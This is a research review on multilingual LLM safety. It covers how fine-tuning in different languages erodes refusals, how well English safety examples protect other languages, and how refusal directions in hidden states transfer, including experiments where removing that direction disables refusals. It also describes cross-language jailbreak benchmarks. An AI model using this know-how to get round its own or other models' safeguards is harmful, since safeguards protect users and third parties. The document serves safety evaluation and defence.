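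The ratio exaggerates this somewhat, because small models often start from lower compliance rates outside English. Gemma's ratio is higher in Hindi (2.5) than in English, but its compliance rate rose less in Hindi (25 percentage points) than in English (35). In Portuguese, compliance rose more than in English by both measures.

The English tests avoid this problem because every fine-tune of a model starts from the same compliance rate. In these tests too, non-English data often weakened refusals more than English data did. Hindi data raised Gemma's English compliance to 76.8%, 11 points higher than English data did, and raised Llama's to 50.5%, 12 points higher. A developer who tested Llama only after English tuning would have seen a rise of four points and might have thought the model fairly robust.

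This pattern did not hold in a smaller experiment with larger models. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 14B in English and Hindi at the gentler setting. Llama's English compliance rose after tuning in either language, but more after English tuning. The Qwen models again became less compliant, by amounts that varied with the language.

### Why high-resource languages sometimes drifted more

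In two of the six models, fine-tuning tended to weaken refusals more in high-resource languages, even though models refuse less reliably in low-resource languages to begin with. Hawkins and colleagues placed each language on an existing scale from 0 to 5 for the amount of data available online. English, Chinese and Spanish are at 5, Portuguese and Hindi at 4, Danish, Greek and Tagalog at 3, and Irish at 2. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this level and the compliance ratio. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratio always increased with the level, and 0 would mean no such tendency.

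In tests in the tuning language, the correlation was 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.70 for Gemma 3 1B. It was positive but not statistically significant for the other four models. In the English tests, it was not significant for any model. The correlation was weaker in the larger model of each family. One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that a small model writes well enough in Spanish to give a usable harmful answer after tuning, but not in Irish or Tagalog.

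Each correlation rests on only nine languages, and Irish, the lowest on the scale, also had the worst training data. Native speakers checked a tenth of the examples in each language and judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Another 26% of the Irish examples contained smaller errors, and 57% were fully accurate. Models fine-tuned on Irish therefore learned partly from examples that didn't make sense, so their results can't show what good Irish data would do. Tagalog had few outright errors, but 39% of its examples were only partly accurate.

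Translating the answers back into English was less accurate for the same two languages, Irish and Tagalog. In samples of 100 answers per language, NLLB preserved the meaning of 74% in those two, 99% in Hindi and at least 91% in every other language. If a mistranslation turns a harmful answer into something useless, the judge will count it as a refusal. Part of this error should cancel when the tuned model is compared with the original, because the researchers translated both models' answers in the same way, but not if tuning also changed how clearly the model wrote. The evidence that high-resource languages drift more is therefore suggestive for two very small models and weak for the rest.

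### Refusals can change while ability stays the same

Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a fine-tuned model's capability and whether it keeps its refusals. They compared changes in English compliance with changes in score on a shortened version of the MMLU exam. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance tended to be higher where the score was higher. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose as the score fell, and in three other models it generally fell while the score held steady or improved. The researchers call this a decoupling of safety from capability. Customers usually test whether fine-tuning improved the model at its task, and may assume that a model that works well has kept its refusals, but they cannot tell from an exam score whether it has.

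Decoupling has a limit, however, because a model that has lost the ability to write can't comply with any request. Qwen3 0.6B complied less with both harmless and harmful requests after tuning, and the researchers suspect that it was breaking down, so its fall to 4.8% compliance in Hindi is hard to count as a gain in safety. When they trained models for five passes instead of one, compliance often dropped to zero, which they attribute to a collapse in ability.

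The drop in compliance can occur without damage to the model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on English tasks with answers that a program could check. Qwen3 4B, trained on school mathematics, improved from 57.7% to 72.8% on the task and apparently became safer, as its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

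Another of their fine-tunes shows how much the choice of judge can affect the result. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter. The safety classifier they used, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the harmful rate for the version with the best exam accuracy was 48.7%. SORRY-Bench's rules count such answers as refusals, which can make the same model look much safer.

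Compliance and harm are different measurements, even when the text is coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same models on Alpaca and found that compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. The two rates agreed least in Llama 3.2 1B, the model in the table above. Over five passes, its harmfulness fell while its compliance rose overall. The increase in its English compliance after Hindi tuning is therefore good evidence that refusals weakened, but a less reliable guide to how much harm the new answers would do.

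### How far the models moved internally

To find out why the same data affected models so differently, Hawkins and colleagues looked at their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They used 44 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, one per topic, and 44 harmless ones. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

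$$v_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, h_\ell(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, h_\ell(x)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of request $x$, and $v_\ell$ points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. This is not quite the same as a refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, because a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply.

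The drift is the change in this direction after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - v_\ell^{\text{original}}$$

The researchers measured the drift about four fifths of the way through each model, where the tuned and original versions had usually diverged clearly. They reduced each drift to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and used the length of the resulting vector as the size of the drift.

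Fine-tuning on English data produced the largest drift in five of the six models, but often changed their compliance rates less than fine-tuning on other languages did. In both Llama models, compliance rose most with the smallest drifts, and refusals returned with larger ones. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B refused more after small drifts and moved back towards their original rate after larger ones. Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B showed no consistent pattern, so this analysis does not explain the study's most extreme results.

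The researchers suggest that a small drift disturbs the model's boundary between harmful and harmless requests without rebuilding it, leaving the model uncertain about harmful requests in English. When uncertain, Llama tends to comply, while the 4B Gemma and Qwen models tend to refuse. On this account, English tuning changes more inside the model but leaves the boundary working.

This would explain the pattern, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not deliberately shift the direction to test whether compliance changed. Distance also doesn't show which way a model moved. In their plots, models fine-tuned on English consistently sit apart from the others, and those fine-tuned on Spanish and Portuguese often sit close together. English data may push a model in a direction that matters less for refusals, in which case the distance would be irrelevant.

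Kim and colleagues found that larger changes produced more harmful compliance, the opposite of the Llama result here. But they varied the training settings and measured how far all the weights had moved, while Hawkins and colleagues varied the language and measured one direction in the hidden states. A model could change a lot in its weights but little in this direction, or the reverse, so both findings may be right. Neither supports using the size of the internal change alone as a safety test.

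### Does this contradict the idea that safety is shared?

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, concluded that multilingual models store much of their safety information in a form shared by all their languages, so damage in one language spreads to others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that safety failures spread across eight languages, though unevenly. These findings suggest that safeguards might weaken in all languages together, but they don't obviously explain why Hindi data affects a model so differently from English data with the same content.

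The two views agree on the main point. Portuguese and Hindi data weakened English refusals in both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which would be surprising if each language had separate safeguards. The unequal effects are weaker evidence against shared safeguards than they seem. Poppi and colleagues trained on deliberately harmful examples, which teach a model directly to comply, so refusals should change in the same direction in every affected language. Harmless examples change refusals only as a side effect, which may well depend on the language and the model.

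The result hardest to reconcile with a single shared safeguard is that of Llama 3.2 1B after Hindi tuning at the stronger setting, where compliance rose by 16 points in English but fell by nine in Hindi. The fall in Hindi might reflect lost ability, since incoherent answers count as refusals and both rates rose at the gentler setting. However, when the researchers checked how well each fine-tuned model predicted Wikipedia text in its own language, only the Irish models stood out, which is some evidence against lost ability in Hindi. Lost ability remains possible because that test doesn't show whether a model can write a coherent answer to a difficult request.

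A result from a larger model is another reason for caution. Poppi and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the open-source community had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It gave harmful answers to 2.9% of MultiJail requests in Turkish and 0.9% in English, compared with 1.3% in English for the original model. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed, which lowers the rate, but fine-tuning in Turkish still left English refusals intact. The Gemma experiment used a different model size, training settings and data, any of which could explain the different result.

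So the results don't conflict if safeguards are only partly shared between languages. The shared part explains how fine-tuning on Hindi data can damage refusals in English. But an English test can't replace a Hindi one, because refusals change by different amounts in the two languages, and occasionally in opposite directions.

### Small models and no safety examples

The study's strongest evidence comes from models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. People fine-tune models this small especially to run on phones and laptops, and the researchers advise particular care with them. The experiment with 8B and 14B models covered only English and Hindi, and none of the results apply directly to the much larger models that companies offer through fine-tuning services.

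The nine-language experiment also tested each model only in English and in the language of its training data. It doesn't show what happens when a customer tunes a model in English and then serves Hindi speakers, or whether Portuguese data weakens refusals in Greek. The experiment tuned all the models on versions of the same 1,000 examples and measured the outcome with a single benchmark. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' English experiments, the result could depend on the benchmark. After tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's requests but less safe on a set from BeaverTails.

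Hawkins and colleagues included no safety examples in any of their training mixes. Gemma's rise from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese shows why a customer might need them, but they did not test whether English or Portuguese safety examples would have prevented it.

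## How far English safety examples protect other languages

Suppose a developer trains a general model on English safety examples and then tests whether it refuses harmful requests in Slovenian. Any improvement there is safety transfer in its simplest form. A provider who mixes the same examples into a customer's Slovenian fine-tuning job needs something harder, because the examples have to preserve Slovenian refusals while a much larger amount of Slovenian data may be weakening them. In both cases the benefit is a difference between two harmful compliance rates in the tested language $L$, but the starting points differ:

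$$\text{benefit of safety training} = \text{rate}_L(\text{original}) - \text{rate}_L(\text{original + English safety})$$

$$\text{benefit of safety mixing} = \text{rate}_L(\text{customer data}) - \text{rate}_L(\text{customer data + English safety})$$

Most published experiments measure the benefit of safety training. Few directly test mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data for a non-English task, and the closest test covers two models and four languages.

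### Two sizes of Llama in twelve languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues, who built the RefusEU test set, ran the most controlled test of English-only safety training. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had altered to disable refusals by removing the refusal direction. On average across twelve European languages, the 8B model complied with 59% of harmful requests and the 70B model with 68%. The researchers then taught both models to refuse again, using either English examples alone or examples in several languages.

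Each training example contained a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable than they were in the starting model. The loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+ \mid u)}{p_0(a^+ \mid u)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a^- \mid u)}{p_0(a^- \mid u)}\right]\right)$$

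where $u$ is the request, $a^+$ the refusal, $a^-$ the harmful answer, $p_0$ the starting model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, only makes the desired answer more probable.

The table gives average harmful compliance rates on RefusEU. The researchers classed Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although all six have more text online than Swahili. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource.

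| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
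| Meta's original model | not applicable | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Training on fewer than 3,000 English examples removed most of the harmful compliance in every language, but the protection was uneven. After English-only training, the 70B model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in English, but with 13.5% of those in Slovak and 19.8% of those in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages lowered those two rates to 0.7% and 1.5%. The training and test requests covered the same 14 categories of harm, so unfamiliar kinds of harm can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude from this that English-only alignment doesn't ensure safety in other languages.

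The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, and no run used 34,668 English examples, so the effect of the extra examples can't be separated from the effect of the extra languages. Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because with 17,334 examples from the six high-resource languages, the 70B model still complied with 11.1% of Slovenian requests.

The case for multilingual data is much weaker for the smaller, 8B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all twelve languages gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but in their table the 8B model averaged 3.5% across all languages after twelve-language training and 2.5% after English-only training.

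### Why the smaller model looks safer

After English-only training, the 70B model complied with requests in low-resource languages almost three times as often as the 8B model. Larger models are usually better at other languages, so one might have expected the 70B model's refusals to transfer better.

Part of the reason may be that the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of Slovak requests it answered in Slovak fell from 74% before training to 23% afterwards, and the share of German requests it answered in German fell from 88% to 45%. The other answers were presumably mostly in English, the language of all the training examples. A model that answers Slovak requests in English may be able to reuse its English refusals. The 70B model kept answering in the user's language at least 99% of the time, so it had to refuse Slovak requests in Slovak.

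Some of the small model's protection did not depend on switching languages. It answered 99.9% of Spanish requests in Spanish, yet its compliance in Spanish fell from 73.5% to 0.4%. English examples can therefore teach a model to refuse in another language, at least one as widely used as Spanish.

English-only training also made the 8B model worse at ordinary tasks in low-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave it 50 simple tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and had another model grade the results from 1 to 5. The average correctness grade in these languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14. Scores on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the exam would have missed the decline.

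Model size therefore matters, but a low compliance rate can hide its effects. The larger model kept its ability in the other languages, lost little general ability, and gained more from safety examples in those languages. Two models from one family aren't enough to tell whether the pattern continues at other sizes.

### Do related languages protect each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other eleven languages separately. They conclude that safety transfers better between related languages and give Polish–Czech and Portuguese–Spanish as examples. These are some of the harmful compliance rates behind that conclusion:

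| Trained in | Tested in Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Portuguese | 2.1% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Italian | 12.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 7.6% | 25.8% |
| Polish | 4.7% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| Czech | 5.1% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| Latvian | 26.1% | 22.1% | 33.0% | 23.9% | 8.1% |

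Training tends to affect related languages similarly. Whatever language the researchers trained on, the Spanish and Portuguese rates were usually close, as were the Polish and Czech rates. Spanish training also protected Portuguese much better than it protected Latvian.

But a related language isn't necessarily the best source of safety examples. English training protected Spanish, Portuguese, Polish and Czech better than training in each language's partner did. Sometimes relatedness hardly helped. The model complied with 12.4% of Spanish requests after Italian training, compared with 3.4% after German training. It complied with 18.0% of Lithuanian requests after training in Latvian, Lithuanian's closest living relative, compared with 14.7% after Polish training.

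How well the model already knew the training language may have mattered more. Averaged over all twelve test languages, compliance was 2.5% after English training and 20.8% after Latvian training. Poor Latvian data doesn't seem to explain the difference. Only 63 of 100 sampled harmful answers in the Latvian set were actually dangerous, but the French set had the same number, and average compliance after French training was 3.5%. These runs all used the 8B model, so switching between languages may have affected the results too. They give a customer who works in Czech no reason to prefer Polish safety examples to English ones.

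### Less consistent results with supervised fine-tuning

Most customer jobs use supervised fine-tuning, where English examples give less consistent results. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared safety fine-tuning on English examples alone with fine-tuning on both English and Italian examples. They used small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, most of which were already less safe in Italian than in English. English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to make a model safer in Italian and made some models worse.

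Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem either. The bilingual version repeatedly did worse than other safety methods. Prompt engineering, which changes the model's instructions but not its weights, was generally effective. Wu and Brandao conclude that developers need to test each language separately.

Italian has plenty of training text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain these failures. Krasnodębska and colleagues got far better results in Italian, where English-only DPO cut the 8B Llama's compliance from 64.3% to 2.9%. The training method and the starting point may each explain some of the difference. Their model had lost its refusals and had a lot to regain, whereas an ordinary released model already refuses many requests, and more training can disturb that. Chance may also have made the results less consistent, since small fine-tuned models varied a lot between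 random seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, also used supervised fine-tuning and found that the benefit in other languages depended heavily on the model, which English tests alone would not have shown. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 of the English safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues, then tested them on MultiJail. In English, Llama's harmful compliance rate fell from 10.2% to 0.6% and Qwen's from 21.9% to 1.9%. Across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, Llama's average rate fell from 32.6% to 16.0%, but Qwen's barely changed, from 22.2% to 21.6%.

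A large gap can also remain after a developer's full safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, on 200 harmful requests. The model complied with none of them in English, but with 13.7% of the translated versions, averaged over 60 languages. Some of the increase may come from the translated versions also replacing some of the original details with new ones. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, complying with 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones.

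Other recent work is more favorable to English data. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that English-only safety tuning consistently made models that handle both text and images safer in languages absent from training. The method still needs some non-English data, because it updates only a small set of neurons, which the researchers find by comparing several languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on high-resource languages alone, and the model complied with only 3.87% of MultiJail requests, though versions whose training included other languages did consistently better.

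### Toxic language transfers better

The best results for English-only training come from work on toxic language, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the models the openings of about 1,000 texts in each of 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations per opening. An automated scorer rated the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more, averaged over the languages.

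| Model | Before | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The effect is large and consistent. It appeared even in the Llama models, which had seen relatively little text in other languages. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of those models' parameters, but all the parameters of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The generated text also became somewhat less fluent on average, and most of the larger models produced less varied text.

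Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, later confirmed that English DPO reduces toxicity in other languages, but they put more emphasis on its drawbacks. Across seven models and 20 languages, they found that English training often made models write worse in other languages or answer in the wrong one. In one example, a Llama 3.1 model completed a German prompt without toxic language, but no longer in German. They excluded answers in the wrong language from the toxicity scores, so language switching alone can't explain the lower scores.

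### What may explain the difference

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that English training transfers poorly when the task is to refuse malicious instructions. One plausible reason is that avoiding toxic language is easier. A model can pass a toxicity test by continuing a hateful sentence blandly. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise what the user wants, even when the request is worded politely, and then withhold help. In a language the model handles poorly, it may interpret the request well enough to give a harmful answer but not well enough to connect the request with its English safety examples.

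Results from the RefusEU models fit this explanation but don't prove it. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their 8B models on RTP-LX, the prompt set Li and colleagues used. English-only training cut the average rate of unsafe continuations from 18.1% to 1.0%, the lowest rate among the four main training sets. But the same model's refusals also transferred well on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two tasks.

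The training method is another likely cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared DPO on about 25,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic texts. To separate the method from the data, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the DPO set. They found that only DPO was effective against toxicity. DPO trains the model on what to avoid as well as what to produce, which may weaken harmful behaviour that several languages share. This matters for safety mixing because a typical customer fine-tuning job uses only desired answers. But DPO doesn't guarantee equal protection across languages, as the 70B model's Slovenian result shows.

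Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a language's share of the model's original training text also partly predicts how well the reduction in toxicity transfers. Li and colleagues found that transfer was stronger where the model could match sentences with their English translations more accurately. English examples may give almost no protection in some languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. None of the English-only experiments above tested Yoruba, and good results in Spanish or even Latvian are weak evidence of how well English examples would work there.

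### English examples mixed into a non-English job

Shin and Hwang ran the test closest to a customer's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, once without safety examples and once with the English ones mixed in. If they used all 2,000, the safety examples made up roughly 2.5% of the mix, several times the share in Amazon's text recipes for Nova.

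The table gives harmful compliance rates on MultiJail, as graded by Qwen3Guard, the more accurate of the two automated judges. The last column shows the effect of the English safety examples without customer-style data.

| Model | Language | Original | Language data only | Language data and English safety | English safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 35.9% | 12.4% |
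| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 33.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Korean | 11.0% | 40.1% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Bengali | 17.0% | 20.1% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Swahili | 27.2% | 27.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Telugu | 33.5% | 41.2% | 38.7% | 34.3% |

Korean data raised Llama's compliance by 19 points and Qwen's by 29, but mixing in a small share of English safety examples prevented almost the entire increase in both models. The variation between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured is too small to explain these effects. In Llama, the English examples also lowered compliance in the other three languages, though only the Bengali difference is clearly larger than that variation.

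In Qwen, the examples had almost no effect outside Korean. The rate fell by 2.5 points in Telugu and rose slightly in Bengali and Swahili, and all three changes could easily be due to chance. The language data by itself had done little damage in Bengali and Swahili, so the examples had little to prevent. But unlike in Llama, they also didn't reduce the model's existing compliance.

The comparison between languages isn't entirely fair. For Llama, Shin and Hwang used a learning rate six times as high for the Korean data as for Bengali and Telugu, and ten times as high as for Swahili, which may be why the Korean data did the most damage. Learning rate doesn't explain the Qwen result, because Korean, Bengali and Telugu had the same rate and Korean still did by far the most damage.

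The Swahili rates are hard to trust. For the original Llama, Qwen3Guard rated 14.7% of the Swahili answers unsafe, while the other judge, Gemma 3 27B, rated 55.9% unsafe. On a sample of 50 Swahili prompts, the two judges agreed with human labels only 70% and 64% of the time. Both judges' ratings do show, though, that mixing lowered Llama's Swahili rate and left Qwen's about the same.

The same English examples often protected better when Shin and Hwang kept them separate from the language data instead of mixing the two. They trained one copy of a model on the safety examples and another on the language data, then combined the copies by choosing or blending their layers. Llama's average compliance across the four languages was 18.7% with this method and 26.0% with mixing. Qwen's averages were 21.5% and 25.8%, although its Swahili and Telugu rates remained around 30% or higher even with the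 combined model. Part of the weakness may therefore come from the mixing rather than the English examples. A provider could combine models this way without collecting new safety data.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, also mixed English safety examples with multilingual instructions, but measured how helpfully models answered harmless requests that sound risky. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Both received 60,000 ordinary instructions spread evenly over six languages. One also received 20,000 English safety examples, which made up 25% of its training data, while the other received 20,000 more ordinary instructions. A judge then compared the two versions' answers to each request and picked the more helpful one.

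The judge preferred the version without safety examples 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues infer that the safety behaviour "under-activates" outside English, and so interferes with helpful answers less often. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A model that was better at recognising harmless Thai requests would get the same result, and the researchers don't report how often either model complied with harmful requests. The experiment also began with a model that had no prior safety training, so it resembles general safety training more than a typical customer's fine-tuning job.

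General safety training is only a partial proxy for the customer's case. Shin and Hwang's table covers both situations with the same models and examples, so it allows a rough check. In Llama, English safety examples helped in all four languages whether or not the training included language data. In Qwen, they did little for Bengali, Swahili or Telugu in either case. A simple experiment with only English safety examples might therefore help a provider find languages where mixing them into the training data is unlikely to work.

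Training a model on the safety examples alone is a poor way to predict how much protection the customer will get. It usually overstates how safe the final model will be, since compliance was higher in seven of the eight cases when the examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data. It can also understate how much the examples help. Training on them alone lowered Qwen's Korean compliance by less than five points, but adding them to the Korean fine-tuning job prevented a rise of 28 points.

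## Why protection carries over only in part

Shin and Hwang's English safety examples protected Qwen3 8B in Korean but made almost no difference in Bengali or Swahili. Compliance rates can't show why, because a model that fails to detect the harm in a Swahili request gets the same score as one that detects it and complies anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing a model's internal activations for the same request in two languages.

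### How to compare activations

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction with the same subtraction that Hawkins and colleagues used: the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Call the result $r_{\text{en}}$ for English requests and $r_{\text{sw}}$ for Swahili ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree:

$$\cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_{\text{sw}}) = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{sw}}}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert\, \lVert r_{\text{sw}} \rVert}$$

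The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Cosine ignores length, so it can be 1 even when the Swahili signal is very weak. Projecting the Swahili direction onto the English one takes length into account. The result, as a share of the English signal, is the retained component:

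$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{sw}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the English direction were (4, 3), which has a length of 5:

| Swahili direction | Cosine | Retained component |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.8 | 48% |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 1 | 10% |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 0% |

Both measures compare averages, but whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the level of that request's score, which is the projection of its hidden state onto the English direction. For example, a model that refuses requests scoring above 4 and answers the rest would handle English correctly if harmful English requests scored 6 and harmless ones 1. If harmful Swahili requests scored 3 and harmless ones −2, the gap would still be 5 and the retained component 100%, but the model would answer the harmful requests.

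### One direction in 14 languages

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing this direction from chat models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extended the experiment to 14 languages, using machine translations of the same requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests raised harmful compliance to around 90% or more in almost every language. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel. The removal experiment is strong evidence of a shared mechanism because the researchers changed the activations and behaviour changed too.

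If the direction is shared, something else must explain why the models refuse less reliably outside English. The researchers point to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests, but their measure of it is a poor guide to which languages are protected. They used a silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of them in German.

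Before computing each direction, the researchers also dropped harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about how refusals work when they happen than about the requests a model misses. Even so, the English direction worked less well in Yoruba. Adding it cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The researchers warn that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely little data.

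### Weak signals in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a localized version of each. The researchers compared the resulting directions with the English direction at layer 16 of three models. The table gives the retained component for the literal translations.

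| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and half are negative, meaning harmful questions scored slightly lower on the English direction than harmless text did. The values are low mainly because the African-language directions point a different way from the English one. They were 28% to 60% as long as the English direction, so the values would have been in that range if they had pointed the same way.

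Localized questions gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. The cosine between the literal and localized directions was 0.95 to 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues take as evidence that the two versions were nearly identical in meaning. If so, cultural wording isn't the main reason the signal is weak. But the cosine is only an indirect measure of meaning, and the researchers computed both directions by subtracting the same harmless texts, which makes the directions look alike even if the questions differ somewhat.

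The harmless texts are a bigger problem because they came from different datasets. The Twi texts, for example, came from a collection of parallel sentences, and the English ones from a set of prompts built for safety work. The Twi direction may therefore partly reflect the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence. That difference can't explain all the results, since the same Swahili texts gave 27% in Llama and −7% in Mistral. The researchers also had no well-protected language other than English, such as German, with which to compare the retained components.

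Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They didn't alter the activations to see whether refusals changed, and they acknowledge that the way models split Amharic words into fragments probably distorts the measurements. To check behaviour, they estimated the chance that a model would begin a standard refusal, which averaged about 1%. That is very low, but the models also produced a lot of repetition, wrong-language answers and nonsense, which are neither refusals nor harmful help.

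### Why the results disagree

The results depend partly on which languages are tested. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the universal-direction experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three new languages. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The English direction therefore reduced compliance in all three languages, but left much of it in place in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had rarely refused to begin with.

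Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance almost unchanged, at 6%. Ivanova concludes that poorly protected languages don't produce a direction that reliably controls refusals in any language. That is slightly overstated for Tajik, because removing its direction raised Belarusian compliance from 25% to 72%. Similarity between directions also varied by layer. The Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about zero at layer 30, but their similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40. A comparison at one layer, like Oppong and colleagues', can therefore miss similarity that is stronger at other layers.

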